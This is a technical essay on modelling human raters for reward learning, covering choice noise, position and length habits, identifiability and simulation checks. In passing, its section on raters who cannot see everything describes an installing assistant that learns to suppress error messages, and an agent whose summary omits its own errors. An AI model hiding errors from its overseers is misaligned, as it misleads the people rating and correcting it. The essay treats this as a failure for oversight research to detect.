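People probably don't assign probabilities to whole histories. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that they judge by features instead:

S = sum over features of (how strongly the rater believes the feature is present) × (reward for that feature)

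In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, and people watching the video thought it had grasped the ball. An analyst who knows what those raters believed can treat their approval as evidence that grasping is good and give hovering no credit.

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that beliefs of this kind affect ratings. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 211 people (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, IJCAI 2026). Participants helped a cartoon elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes. They all had the same goal, but half read that the ground was stable and half read that it was slippery near the edges. They then rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path beside the holes.

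They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two paths, dragging a path into a better shape, and placing obstacles that stopped the elf and made it replan. None of them saw the elf move, so experience could not change their beliefs.

The instructions changed people's beliefs about slipping, and those who thought slipping more likely gave feedback that favoured longer, safer routes. In total, the instructions shifted feedback by about one standard deviation. Shaheen and colleagues estimate that the measured belief accounted for 0.59 of this shift on maps that looked grassy and 0.33 on maps that looked icy. They found no evidence that the pattern differed between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections probably wouldn't remove the problem.

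The trial gives good evidence that information about the environment changes feedback even when the goal stays fixed. The evidence that it does so by changing raters' beliefs is weaker, because the researchers randomised the instructions and not the beliefs. The measured belief also left a large part of the effect unexplained, perhaps because a single five-point rating captured beliefs poorly or because some people did what they thought the instructions called for. The participants were mostly students at one university, the two instructions were starkly different, and the researchers did not learn a reward from the feedback. Still, asking raters what they think happened, or would happen next, takes little effort and supplies the belief formulas with an input that the analyst would otherwise have to guess.

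### How value becomes choice

A low β and a lapse rate both make raters look inconsistent, but on different pairs. With β = 0.5 and no lapses, raters choose the better answer 62% of the time at a score gap of 1, 95% at a gap of 6 and over 99% at a gap of 10. With β = 1 and the 10% lapse rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the figures are 71%, 95% and 95%. The dataset should include some very easy pairs, because only they show whether raters still make mistakes when the answer is obvious.

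Both models apply the same β to every pair, unlike the formula from Xing described earlier:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × reward difference

In the template, the default is h and attention is β. The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which checking takes effort and people check only as much as seems worthwhile. Attention is 1 divided by the cost of information. With no default and a reward gap of 3, raters choose the better answer 95% of the time if that cost is 1, and 57% of the time if it is 10. Xing offers the formula as a simplification that the theory motivates but doesn't strictly imply.

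An experiment in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) supports letting β vary between comparisons. The researchers set the value of each option, so they knew the exact difference in value in every comparison. People chose less consistently when the comparison was more complex, even after the analysis accounted for that difference. But a model that fits a separate β for every pair has far too many parameters. A more useful model would make β depend on something measurable, for example β = exp(a − b × number of claims to check), which adds only two parameters.

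Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to set β. For each comparison, it estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler one that includes it. Then:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ sets how much suspicion it takes to lower β, and k sets how sharply β falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

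Horter and colleagues tested this on questions with a known right answer and a typical biased answer, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a language model trained with the varying β gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and under 2% after training with any fixed β.

The method works as a filter for suspect data, but it doesn't fit the template for a rater model. Because D depends on which answer the rater chose, the probabilities of the possible choices don't sum to 100%. Suppose the right answer's reward is 1 higher than the biased one's, and D is 0.2 for the right answer and 0.8 for the biased one. The formula gives a 72% chance of choosing the right answer and a 49% chance of choosing the biased one, for a total of 121%. An analyst therefore can't use the formula to simulate raters or fairly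 compare its log loss with that of other candidates.

A low β also misdescribes a consistent bias. Lowering β moves choices towards 50%, but no positive β makes raters prefer the worse answer 75% of the time, as the simulated labels did. Adding a habit term, h, can produce that rate. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 1 in favour of the right answer, h = −2.1 gives log-odds of −1.1, so 75% choose the biased answer. To turn the language model's verdicts into a proper candidate, someone could have it score both answers and include the difference between the scores in h.

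Either way, the language model becomes part of the rater model and needs testing like any other part. On the larger dataset, it identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. For the 21 kinds of bias on which it was more than 85% accurate, training with the varying β beat training with the fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which it was barely better than chance, or worse than chance, the gain was at most one percentage point.

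These figures also depend on labelled data that most projects lack. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the language model where it was systematically backwards, and they chose k and θ using questions with known answers. A developer who collects ratings of kindness has no known answers to use. The biased labels also didn't come from human raters, so the results don't show how often the language model would mistake a sincere but unusual preference for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. A developer could ask people to check a sample of the language model's verdicts, and could repeat the analysis with a different language model.

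If the dataset includes response times, a drift-diffusion model is another candidate. It assumes that evidence builds up in a rater's mind until it reaches a threshold for one answer. In the version that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, the drift, or average speed of this build-up, is β × (value of A − value of B), so large differences produce fast answers. With fixed thresholds and no initial bias toward either answer, the model predicts the same choice probabilities as a Bradley-Terry model, so comparing the two is useful only if the analyst also uses the drift-diffusion model to predict response times.

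### Habits that can pass for values

The simplest habit term combines position and length:

h = δ × side + α × (length of A − length of B)

Side is 1 if A appears on the left and −1 if it appears on the right. *DIAL* (2026) notes that statisticians have added display order to the Bradley-Terry model since at least 1977. Position is easier to handle than length because the same answer can appear on either side without changing its content. Length is part of the answer, and people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers.

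Sun and colleagues show how hard it is to interpret a length term. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a position term, a strength for each AI model and a term for word count. A one-standard-deviation increase in the word-count difference, measured on a log scale, multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.28, which raises its chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. When they added eight other features, such as the numbers of figures and tables, the word-count multiplier fell to 0.81, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.26. More figures, more tables and longer running time each multiplied the odds by about 1.6.

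So voters who seemed to prefer longer reports may have preferred what the extra words added. "More complete" was also their most common reason, given in 61% of the votes that included a reason. A developer who removed the effect of length as a nuisance might also remove something that people wanted. In 37 comparisons, three AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct, and voters chose the more correct report only 40.5% of the time. The sample is small and the AI judges could be wrong about correctness, but the result suggests that the habits should include a term for figures.

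Deciding whether a feature reflects the raters' habits or their values means deciding what the AI system should aim for, which can't be settled from the ratings alone. An experiment can help by testing whether raters prefer a longer version of an answer that adds only padding. If they do, that preference is hard to defend as a value.

### What flexibility costs

Each added part lets a model fit more data and makes its parameters harder to pin down. Xing proves that the ambiguity described earlier for a single pair extends to a whole set of comparisons. Whatever rewards and attention levels an analyst picks, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly:

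default = observed log-odds − attention × reward difference

In Xing's earlier case, A was best and C worst, and the log-odds were 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. Rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C reverse that ranking, yet they give the same log-odds if attention is 1 throughout and the defaults for the three pairs are 1.4, 2.4 and 3.0. A model this flexible fits perfectly but gives no information about which output is best.

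The remedy is to add a part only when there are data, or an assumption the developer will defend, to hold it in place.

| Added part | What could produce similar choices | Data that help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse rate | A lower β | Pairs with an obvious winner |
| β that varies by pair | Smaller reward gaps on some pairs | The same pairs with more time or help for checking |
| Expected future, V(end) | Reward for reaching certain places | Stretches of behaviour that run to the end |
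| Beliefs about what happened | Reward for looking good | Raters' own accounts, or the full record shown to some of them |
| Position term | Reward gaps, if the better answer is often on the left | Swapped order |
| Length term | A real preference for fuller answers | Padded answers with the same content |

Three ways of scoring behaviour, two treatments of belief, three choice rules and two sets of habits make 36 models, enough that one may come out best by luck. A developer can usually rule out most of them based on the task. If raters compare complete chatbot answers, for example, the developer can leave out regret and bootstrapped return. If raters read an agent's own summary of its work, the developer needs a candidate that includes the raters' beliefs, since the agent may have left its errors out of the summary.

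## Checking whether ratings could identify the reward

Before collecting ratings, a developer can check whether they could identify the reward, because this depends only on the rater model and the planned comparisons. If the rater model predicts the same answers to every planned comparison under two reward functions, no number of ratings will tell them apart. This matters only if the two would make the AI system behave differently.

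### Which differences matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise test of whether a source of data is good enough for a purpose. The source passes if any two reward functions that produce the same data also serve that purpose equally well. Most developers want to find the best behaviour, so for them two reward functions are interchangeable if they make the same behaviour optimal.

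As described earlier, the Bradley-Terry model leaves two ambiguities, a constant added to every reward and a trade-off between reward scale and β. By this test, both are usually harmless. But the scale matters if training weighs the reward against something else. For example, developers often penalise a language model for drifting from its original behaviour, and doubling the rewards halves the relative weight of that penalty.

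A less obvious change to the reward is also harmless. Suppose a robot gets 3 extra points for entering the kitchen and loses 3 for leaving it. If every run starts and ends elsewhere, the extra points cancel. Raters' comparisons of complete runs then can't reveal the extra points, which don't change the best behaviour either. This is called potential shaping. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in rewards that economists infer from people's actions.

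The analysis so far assumes unlimited data. A reward can be identifiable in theory even when there are too few ratings to learn it in practice. Suppose one answer is better than another by a gap of 1, and a developer accepts a 5% risk of picking the wrong one. If β is 1, a majority vote of 11 raters is enough. If β is 0.1, raters choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time, and the vote needs about 1,080 of them. Xing proves that the minimum number of ratings grows at least in proportion to 1 / (β × gap)², so a cleverer method wouldn't help much, and no number is enough when β is 0.

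### When a constant reverses the goal

Adding a constant to the reward is harmless when each output gets a single reward, but it can do serious harm when each step of a task has its own reward and the number of steps can vary.

Knox and colleagues show this with the task described earlier, in which each step gives −1 until the agent reaches a goal. An agent five steps away gets −5 by going straight there and −20 by taking 20 steps, so it should take the shortest route. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, each step gives +1. The direct route then earns 5 and the slow one 20, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

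Under the partial return model, in which raters add up the rewards within each clip, this reversal changes no preference between clips of equal length. The total for every two-step clip rises by 4, so the differences between them stay the same. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, the partial return model performed catastrophically on grid tasks that end at a goal unless a workaround was added. They suggest this may be one reason researchers often make every run last the same number of steps, which makes the constant harmless again.

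Comparing clips of different lengths would also determine the constant, because adding 2 per step raises a two-step clip's return by 4 and a three-step clip's by 6. Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry choices based on partial return determine the reward of every possible step if β is known. Their result is more favourable than Knox and colleagues' because they let raters compare clips of any length, even a single step with an empty clip. People probably could not make that last comparison sensibly.

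### Outcomes and gambles

In Knox and colleagues' second example, an agent chooses between a sure reward of 0 and a bet with an even chance of losing 10. If winning the bet gives a reward of 11, the bet is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If winning gives only 9, the bet is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse it.

Suppose raters compare the three outcomes and never make mistakes. They rank winning first, the sure thing second and losing last, whether the prize is 11 or 9. Their answers are therefore the same under both reward functions, even though the best action is different for each.

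Raters who make mistakes are more informative here, because in the Bradley-Terry model the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the gap in reward. With β = 0.1, raters prefer the sure thing to the loss 73% of the time. They prefer the win to the sure thing 75% of the time if the prize is 11 and 71% if it is 9. A developer could therefore work out whether the prize outweighs the loss, but would need about 4,000 ratings of each pair to reduce the margin of error to the difference between 75% and 73%. With β = 1 this would be nearly impossible, because raters would choose the sure thing over the win only about once in 60,000 comparisons for a prize of 11, and once in 8,000 for a prize of 9.

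This information is only as reliable as the assumption about mistakes. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the sizes of the gaps. For instance, if raters make mistakes on 5% of questions regardless of the gap, their mistakes can't be used to tell whether the prize is 11 or 9.

It is safer to ask raters whether the agent should take the bet. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles determine the reward up to its scale and potential shaping, even if raters never err. But raters would have to understand the odds and weigh each outcome by its probability.

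### What judging by regret would settle

If raters judged by regret, meaning how far a decision falls short of the best one available, their ratings would show whether to bet even if the raters saw only outcomes. Whether the bet won or lost, they would approve of it if the prize were 11 and prefer the sure thing if the prize were 9.

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable in general. If raters compare every possible pair of clips of a given length, unlimited ratings determine which behaviour is optimal. A clip has zero regret if it contains only optimal actions and positive regret otherwise, so the clips that raters rank highest show which actions are optimal. The proof requires only that raters choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly on ties, so it holds with or without noise. It also covers tasks of varying length.

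The theorem also relies on other strong assumptions about raters, who must recognise optimal behaviour, disregard luck and have correct beliefs about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy prove that their alternative, in which raters add the value of the future they expect to the rewards in the clip, can recover the right goals even from raters with false beliefs. They assume that some reward function captures the rater's preferences between whole futures, that the rater ranks clips by the futures they imagine will follow, and that the rater thinks where a clip ends has no lasting effect in the long run. The last assumption seems doubtful for mistakes that can't be undone.

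Even if raters judge perfectly by regret, their ratings may not determine what the agent should do when circumstances change. The earlier bet, which pays 11 or loses 10, is worth 0.5 on average. A bet that pays 1 or loses nothing is also worth 0.5, so it produces the same regrets and ratings. If the chance of winning falls to 10%, the first bet is worth −7.9 and the second 0.1, so the agent should refuse under the first reward function and accept under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards can depend on how an action turns out, data of this kind leave the reward almost unconstrained for any action whose consequences differ between training and deployment.

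### Inferring values and mistakes together

The results so far assume that the developer knows how raters choose. Without that assumption very little remains, since any reward function then fits any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that always fit perfectly:

- The person follows a fixed rule and values nothing.
- The person values doing exactly what they did, and pursues this flawlessly.
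- The person hates doing what they did, and flawlessly does whatever they hate most.

The absurd accounts are not much more complicated than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account has to include the details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Preferring the simplest account therefore favours the absurd ones. The claim that realistic accounts are complicated is partly conjecture, since nobody has a complete one to measure. But the earlier result about opposite goals doesn't depend on that claim, and watching the person in more situations wouldn't help.

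Every rater model relies on assumptions to avoid this problem. Requiring β to be positive, for example, rules out raters who deliberately pick the worse output. No set of ratings could confirm that requirement, but few people would dispute it. The assumption that raters pay equal attention to every pair is harder to defend.

Xing's results show how such assumptions narrow the possible rankings. Any ranking fits the data if both attention and default tendencies can vary freely between pairs. But if the developer can rule out default tendencies, the majority must favour the better output in every pair. The order in the earlier example must then be A, B, C, because 60% preferred A to B, 60% A to C and 88% B to C.

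The sizes of the gaps between rewards are still unknown. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit the ratings if attention is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit equally well if attention is about 0.004 for both pairs that include A and stays at 2 for B against C. Knowing the order is enough for a developer who only wants the best answer, but a system that has to weigh a small chance of A against the certainty of B also needs the sizes of the gaps.

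### When raters can't see everything

Raters' beliefs add another ambiguity, which can remain even when the developer knows those beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with the assistant that installs software. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose raters seeing this log think there is a 20% chance that the assistant suppressed errors. If a clean success and a success with suppressed errors are both worth 5, they rate the log 5. If a clean success is worth 0 and one with suppressed errors is worth 25, they still rate it 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 = 5. The ratings are identical, but training on the second reward function would teach the assistant to suppress errors.

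Lang and colleagues characterise this ambiguity exactly. It is the set of changes to the returns (the total rewards of whole runs) that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the raters' beliefs, whatever the raters observe. In symbols, it is ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ adds up the rewards in each run and B averages those totals over what raters believe happened.

Lang and colleagues also tested the idea on four simulated cases. The standard method, which assumes that raters see everything, never found the best behaviour. A method given the raters' true beliefs found it in three cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck because the reward was still ambiguous.

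In practice, a developer has to estimate raters' beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in the estimate causes only a small error in the inferred returns, provided that the true beliefs leave no ambiguity. Without that condition there is no such guarantee, so the developer should check for ambiguity before refining the estimate.

Lang and Forré give a condition under which the ambiguity disappears when raters judge by features. Roughly, the combinations of features that raters believe they have seen must be varied enough to reconstruct every combination that can actually occur. Suppose people value fluency and accuracy but treat fluency as a sign of accuracy, so they always believe the two are equal. The developer can then learn only the sum of the two rewards from their ratings. The developer could separate the rewards by attaching a fact-check to some answers, so that raters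 see fluent answers they know are wrong.

### Checking a planned dataset

The simplest check is whether the comparisons connect all the outputs into one network, with a line between any two outputs that raters will compare. Xing notes that Bradley-Terry rewards are unique up to a single constant if they do. If the outputs form two separate networks, each has its own constant, and the data can't show whether outputs in one are better than outputs in the other. This is normal for chatbots, since raters usually compare answers to the same prompt. It is harmless when the system only has to choose between answers to one prompt, but a rule such as "refuse if the best answer scores below 2" compares rewards across prompts. Any consistency across prompts comes from how the reward model generalises, not from the ratings.

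Even if the comparisons connect all the outputs, they can be too sparse to identify every reward. If an output wins every comparison, the Bradley-Terry fit keeps improving as that output's estimated reward rises, so there is no finite best estimate.

The analyst next looks for flat directions in the likelihood, which are ways of changing several parameters together without changing how well the model fits. The analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the log loss. If the loss barely changes, the data barely constrain that parameter. For example, the plot for β is perfectly flat when rescaling the rewards can offset the change in β.

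The information matrix finds such directions without repeated fitting. For each comparison, the analyst lists how much the log-odds would change if each parameter rose slightly. The comparison's contribution to the matrix is:

q × (1 − q) × (list as a column) × (list as a row)

Here q is the predicted probability of choosing A. The full matrix is the sum of these contributions, and its rank is the number of independent parameter directions that the data determine. If the rank is smaller than the number of parameters, at least one direction is flat. Xing shows that the matrix for a single pair has rank at most one, however often raters judge the pair, so ratings of one pair can't separate the reward gap, attention and the default tendency.

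The position term described earlier gives a simple example with two parameters, the reward gap and the position term. If A is always on the left, every comparison has the list (1, 1), so the rank is one and the data determine only the sum of the parameters. Showing A on the right in some comparisons adds the list (1, −1), which raises the rank to two, so the data determine each parameter.

Full rank doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. In the earlier case, 80% of raters chose A when it was on the left and 60% chose it when it was on the right. With 1,000 ratings split evenly between the two orders, the 95% margin of error on the reward gap is about 0.14. If A appears on the right only 10 times, the rank is still two, but the margin is 0.64. The analyst should therefore check the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how tightly the data constrain each direction. A direction with an eigenvalue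 close to zero is nearly flat.

This check covers only small changes around one set of parameter values, so it misses distant values that fit the ratings equally well, such as those produced by flipping the sign of every reward and of β. Fitting from many starting points can find some of these alternatives. The matrix for a large neural network is too big to inspect, but the analyst can run the check on a simpler model that gives each output its own reward. Models with several types of rater need further checks. All these checks assume the rater model is correct, so passing them doesn't show that real raters follow it.

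### Assumptions and questions that break a tie

When two explanations fit the ratings equally well, the easiest remedy is to make an assumption that rules one out, but that assumption needs a justification. A developer might assume that raters pay equal attention to every pair of short answers, because they can read those answers in full. The same assumption would be hard to defend for pairs that mix short answers with long computer programs.

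*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that what we can learn about someone's rewards can depend heavily on what we assume about their mistakes. It studies a person who is still learning to act well. If we assume only that their average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks to zero over time, we can learn from their actions which action they prefer in each situation, but nothing general about how they rank the rest. If their mistakes follow a formula like Bradley-Terry's, in which worse actions are rarer, we can estimate the rewards too. But the paper notes that this formula isn't a realistic account of limited human reasoning, since people would have to know the value of every action to follow it exactly.

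Another remedy is to use a task whose reward the developer already knows. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a player serving in a game, who earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Because the reward is known, the player's choices reveal the player's beliefs, given some restrictions on what those beliefs could be. A developer could similarly plant a serious factual error in one of two otherwise identical answers. If raters choose the correct answer only half the time, they are missing errors of that kind, and an even split on similar pairs is poor evidence that the answers are equally good. The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, or the developer will misjudge how attentive the raters are.

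Questions about single responses can help too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response an average reward and a spread. Comparisons can't identify both, because multiplying every average and every spread by the same number changes no prediction. The paper proves that they become identifiable if we also know how often each response exceeds two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the average and standard deviation must both be 1. With the first threshold alone, they could both be 2 and fit just as well. In practice, the thresholds would be questions such as "is this answer acceptable?", and raters would have to understand those questions the same way.

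### Response times

Response times can reveal how strongly a rater prefers an answer. This helps because noisy choices don't reveal preferences unless we assume something about the noise, a problem Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) address in *Time Will Tell*. Suppose a rater's impression of a pair varies, so that A seems better by 1 on 60% of occasions and B seems better by 3 on the other 40%. The rater usually chooses A, although B is better by 0.6 on average. If strong impressions produce fast answers, the rater will choose B more quickly than A, which suggests that the majority choice is misleading. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that when response times meet a certain condition, choices reveal preferences without any assumption about the distribution of the noise.

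The drift-diffusion model described earlier makes the link exact. If v is the average speed at which evidence builds up, a is the threshold and the noise has a standard size, the formulas are:

log-odds of choosing A = 2 × a × v

(share choosing A − share choosing B) / average decision time = v / a

Choices give the product of a and v, and times add their ratio, so together they determine both.

| | Threshold a | Speed v | Share choosing A | Average decision time |
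|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters, weak evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| Hasty raters, strong evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) proves that fitting the ratio of average choice to average response time recovers the right model, as long as rival models predict different ratios for some pairs. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar ratio to infer the rewards of unfamiliar raters, and proves that choices alone are not always enough to infer them. The method in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) keeps small errors in the model of response times from biasing the reward.

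Reading time is a serious obstacle to using response times for text. If raters need 30 seconds to read two answers, the average times in the table become 30.92 and 30.23 seconds, and ordinary differences in reading speed would hide the 0.69-second gap. It might help to record when a rater finishes reading, or to show the answers before the buttons. Most projects can't yet test any of this on their existing data, because standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026).

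Xing tested how informative response times are, using an existing dataset in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap in closeness between the bars was known for all 31,854 comparisons. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

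Xing argues that response times could therefore help separate a near-tie from a large difference that raters struggle to detect. This seems right when raters perceive at least part of the difference. But the speed v is β times the reward gap, so a flaw that nobody notices adds nothing to v, and raters will answer as slowly as they would for a true tie. The experiment doesn't test this case because the bars were in plain view.

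### Gaze and highlighting

Tracking where raters look could help with flaws they miss. In the same dataset, each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step on the seven-point scale of true gaps. But people may look longer at an option because they already favour it. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) found that gaze predicted people's choices between AI-generated images with 68% accuracy, and that the shift in gaze that signalled a choice came only about a second before the answer. Gaze is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they prefer.

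Data on where raters look is more useful for finding out what they overlooked. In the earlier example of two summaries, raters might split evenly because the caveat doesn't matter to them or because they miss it. If most of them never look at the sentence containing the caveat, it becomes much more likely that they missed it. But looking at the sentence doesn't show that they noticed the caveat, since a rater can look at a sentence without taking it in.

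An experiment would be cheaper and more decisive than eye-tracking. The developer could highlight the caveat for a random half of the raters and an unimportant sentence for the other half. If 95% of the first group prefer the summary with the caveat, while the second group still splits evenly, raters had probably been missing the caveat. The second group needs a highlighted sentence too because highlighting anything may suggest to raters that they should care about it.

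## Testing the analysis on simulated raters

Even when ratings could identify the reward, the analysis may fail to find it because there are too few ratings, the fitting algorithm stops at a poor answer, or the code contains a bug. The developer can detect these failures by simulating raters with known rewards and comparing those rewards with what the analysis returns. Simulation needs only computing time, so the developer can do it before paying for any ratings.

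### Recovering known values

Parameter recovery means simulating answers with known parameters, fitting the model to them and checking that the known values come back. For a rater model, the steps are:

1. Choose true values for every parameter, such as the reward of each output and the strength of any position habit. Vary them from one simulated dataset to the next.
2. Simulate the study as planned, with the same number of raters, the same pairs, the same repeats and the same left-right orders. For each comparison, calculate the probability of choosing A and draw a random answer with that probability.
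3. Fit the model to the simulated answers, using the code intended for the real ones.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and plot the recovered values against the true ones.
5. Plot the recovered values of different parameters against each other.

If recovery is good, the points in the first plot lie close to the diagonal. Wilson and Collins, in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise looking at the plot as well as the correlation, because recovery can be good for some values and poor for others. The correlation also doesn't detect some kinds of bias, and is perfect even if every recovered reward gap is 80% of the true one.

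Poor recovery can mean that the study has too little data, that the code has a bug, or that the fitting algorithm stopped before it found the best fit. Wilson and Collins say that, in their experience, a bug is fairly likely. The third cause is easy to check in simulation, where the true values are known. The best-fitting values must have a log loss at least as low as the true values on the same answers, so if the true values have a lower loss, the algorithm missed the best fit.

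The usual remedy is to start the search from several random points and keep the best result. There is no rule for how many starts are enough, so Wilson and Collins suggest plotting the best score against the number of starts and stopping when it levels off. In their example, a two-parameter model of memory and learning, the fit barely improved after the third start. A plain Bradley-Terry model with a separate reward for each output needs only one start, because its loss has no local minima worse than the global minimum. Lapse rates, mixtures of rater types and neural networks can create such minima.

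The second plot shows whether parameters trade off against each other. If a developer repeatedly simulated the earlier study, with 1,000 ratings of one pair and A on the right only 10 times, the recovered reward gap and position term would have a correlation of about −0.97. When the estimated gap is too high, the estimated position term is almost always too low, so neither estimate is very informative on its own. If A appeared equally often on each side, the correlation would be only about 0.2.

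Such trade-offs are common in models built like rater models. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, found strong correlations between parameters in several prominent models that combine a formula for subjective value with a probabilistic choice rule. In their simulations, these correlations made it harder to detect differences between groups of people. Assuming a constant error rate helped, but in a rater model, as noted earlier, we can't learn the sizes of the reward gaps from errors that occur at a constant rate.

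Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, give a typical example of successful recovery. They simulated 100 people who each made 300 choices among four options with changing payoffs. The model had three parameters, which were a bonus for options with uncertain payoffs, a tendency to repeat the last choice, and β. They estimated each parameter's group average and spread, and the 90% intervals for all six estimates contained the true values.

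It is reassuring that all six intervals contained their true values, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from a single simulated experiment. If the intervals were too narrow and each contained its true value only 80% of the time, all six would still contain theirs in about a quarter of experiments, assuming independent errors. Repeating the whole simulation 100 times would show that the intervals miss too often.

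### Choosing values that real raters show

Recovery depends on the values the developer simulates. Suppose one output is better than another by 1. Over 100 comparisons, a rater with a β of 5 makes 0.7 mistakes on average and a rater with a β of 10 makes practically none. Half the time the first rater also makes no mistakes, so no analysis could reliably tell the two apart. A β of 0.5 is much easier to distinguish from a β of 1. Wilson and Collins found the same pattern in a simulation of people learning which of two slot machines pays more, where the analysis recovered β accurately only within a certain range.

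They recommend taking the range from a fit to the real data or, if there are no data yet, from published fits of the same model. For a new model, they suggest simulating as wide a range as possible to find where recovery fails. Failure outside the range of real raters doesn't matter. After fitting the real ratings, the developer should check that the estimates lie where recovery was good, and run new simulations if they don't.

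If the simulated outputs have a wider range of rewards than the real ones, recovery looks better than it is. Suppose the estimated rewards are typically off by 0.3. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation with the estimates is 0.96. But when a developer compares several answers from the same strong chatbot, the standard deviation may be only 0.2, which lowers the correlation to 0.55.

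Copying the spread from a first fit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the estimated rewards contain sampling error and so vary more than the true ones. In this example, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.36, and a simulation with that spread would give a correlation of 0.77. The developer should therefore also try a narrower spread than the fitted one.

### What a missing position term does

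Leaving a habit out of a model can distort the estimates of the model's other parameters, even when the habit itself is of no interest. Wilson and Collins simulated people who were learning which of two options paid more, and who in some blocks of trials also favoured the option on the left. They then fitted the learning model with and without a term for this side bias. The model without the term recovered both the learning rate and β poorly, while the model with it recovered all the parameters much more accurately. A model without the term can only treat choices caused by the bias as noise, which distorts β and, through it, the other estimates.

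Position habits in ratings have the same effect. The table shows the reward gap that a Bradley-Terry model without a position term would estimate from unlimited ratings, with each answer shown on the left in half of them. The moderate habit adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the left-hand answer, so raters choose it 73% of the time when the answers are equally good. The strong habit adds 2, which raises that to 88%.

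| True gap | Gap returned, moderate habit | Gap returned, strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 1.83 |

On a recovery plot, these points would fall below the diagonal. Small gaps shrink by a larger proportion than large ones. If all gaps shrank by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same and the developer could correct the gaps by rescaling. Gaps may also shrink more on some prompts than on others, for instance if raters rely on position when the answers are long and tiring to read. A reward model trained on such data would understate differences in quality on the prompts where raters read least.

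An uneven split of orders does more damage because it creates false gaps in reward. If two answers are equally good but A is on the left 80% of the time, the moderate habit alone gives A a reward advantage of 0.57.

Knox and colleagues enter every comparison into their data twice, the second time with the order and the answer reversed, partly so that the learned reward can't pick up effects of order. This stops the fitted model from favouring a side, but it doesn't correct answers already biased by raters' habit of favouring one. If A won too often because it was usually on the left, it still wins too often in the reversed copies. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each copy the same loss as the original, so the fitted rewards don't change. The copies shouldn't count as extra ratings, since that would make the margins of error too small by a factor of 1.4.

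If the orders are balanced, including a position term protects against position bias with little loss of precision. In the earlier study of one pair with 500 ratings in each order, estimating the term widens the margin of error on the reward gap by about 2%.

A single position term for all raters isn't always enough. Suppose half the raters favour the left and half favour the right, equally strongly. Swapping the order then changes nothing on average, so a shared position term comes out at zero, but the gaps still shrink as they do in the table. Correcting this requires a separate position term for each rater. A developer who simulated only raters with the same habit would miss this problem.

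### Recovering the right model

Parameter recovery assumes the model is correct, while model recovery checks whether the planned comparison can tell which model produced the answers. The developer simulates many datasets from each candidate model, fits every candidate to every dataset, and records which one scores best on the measure planned for the real ratings. The results go in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each model that produced data and a column for each model that scored best. If recovery were perfect, every model would score best on all of its own datasets.

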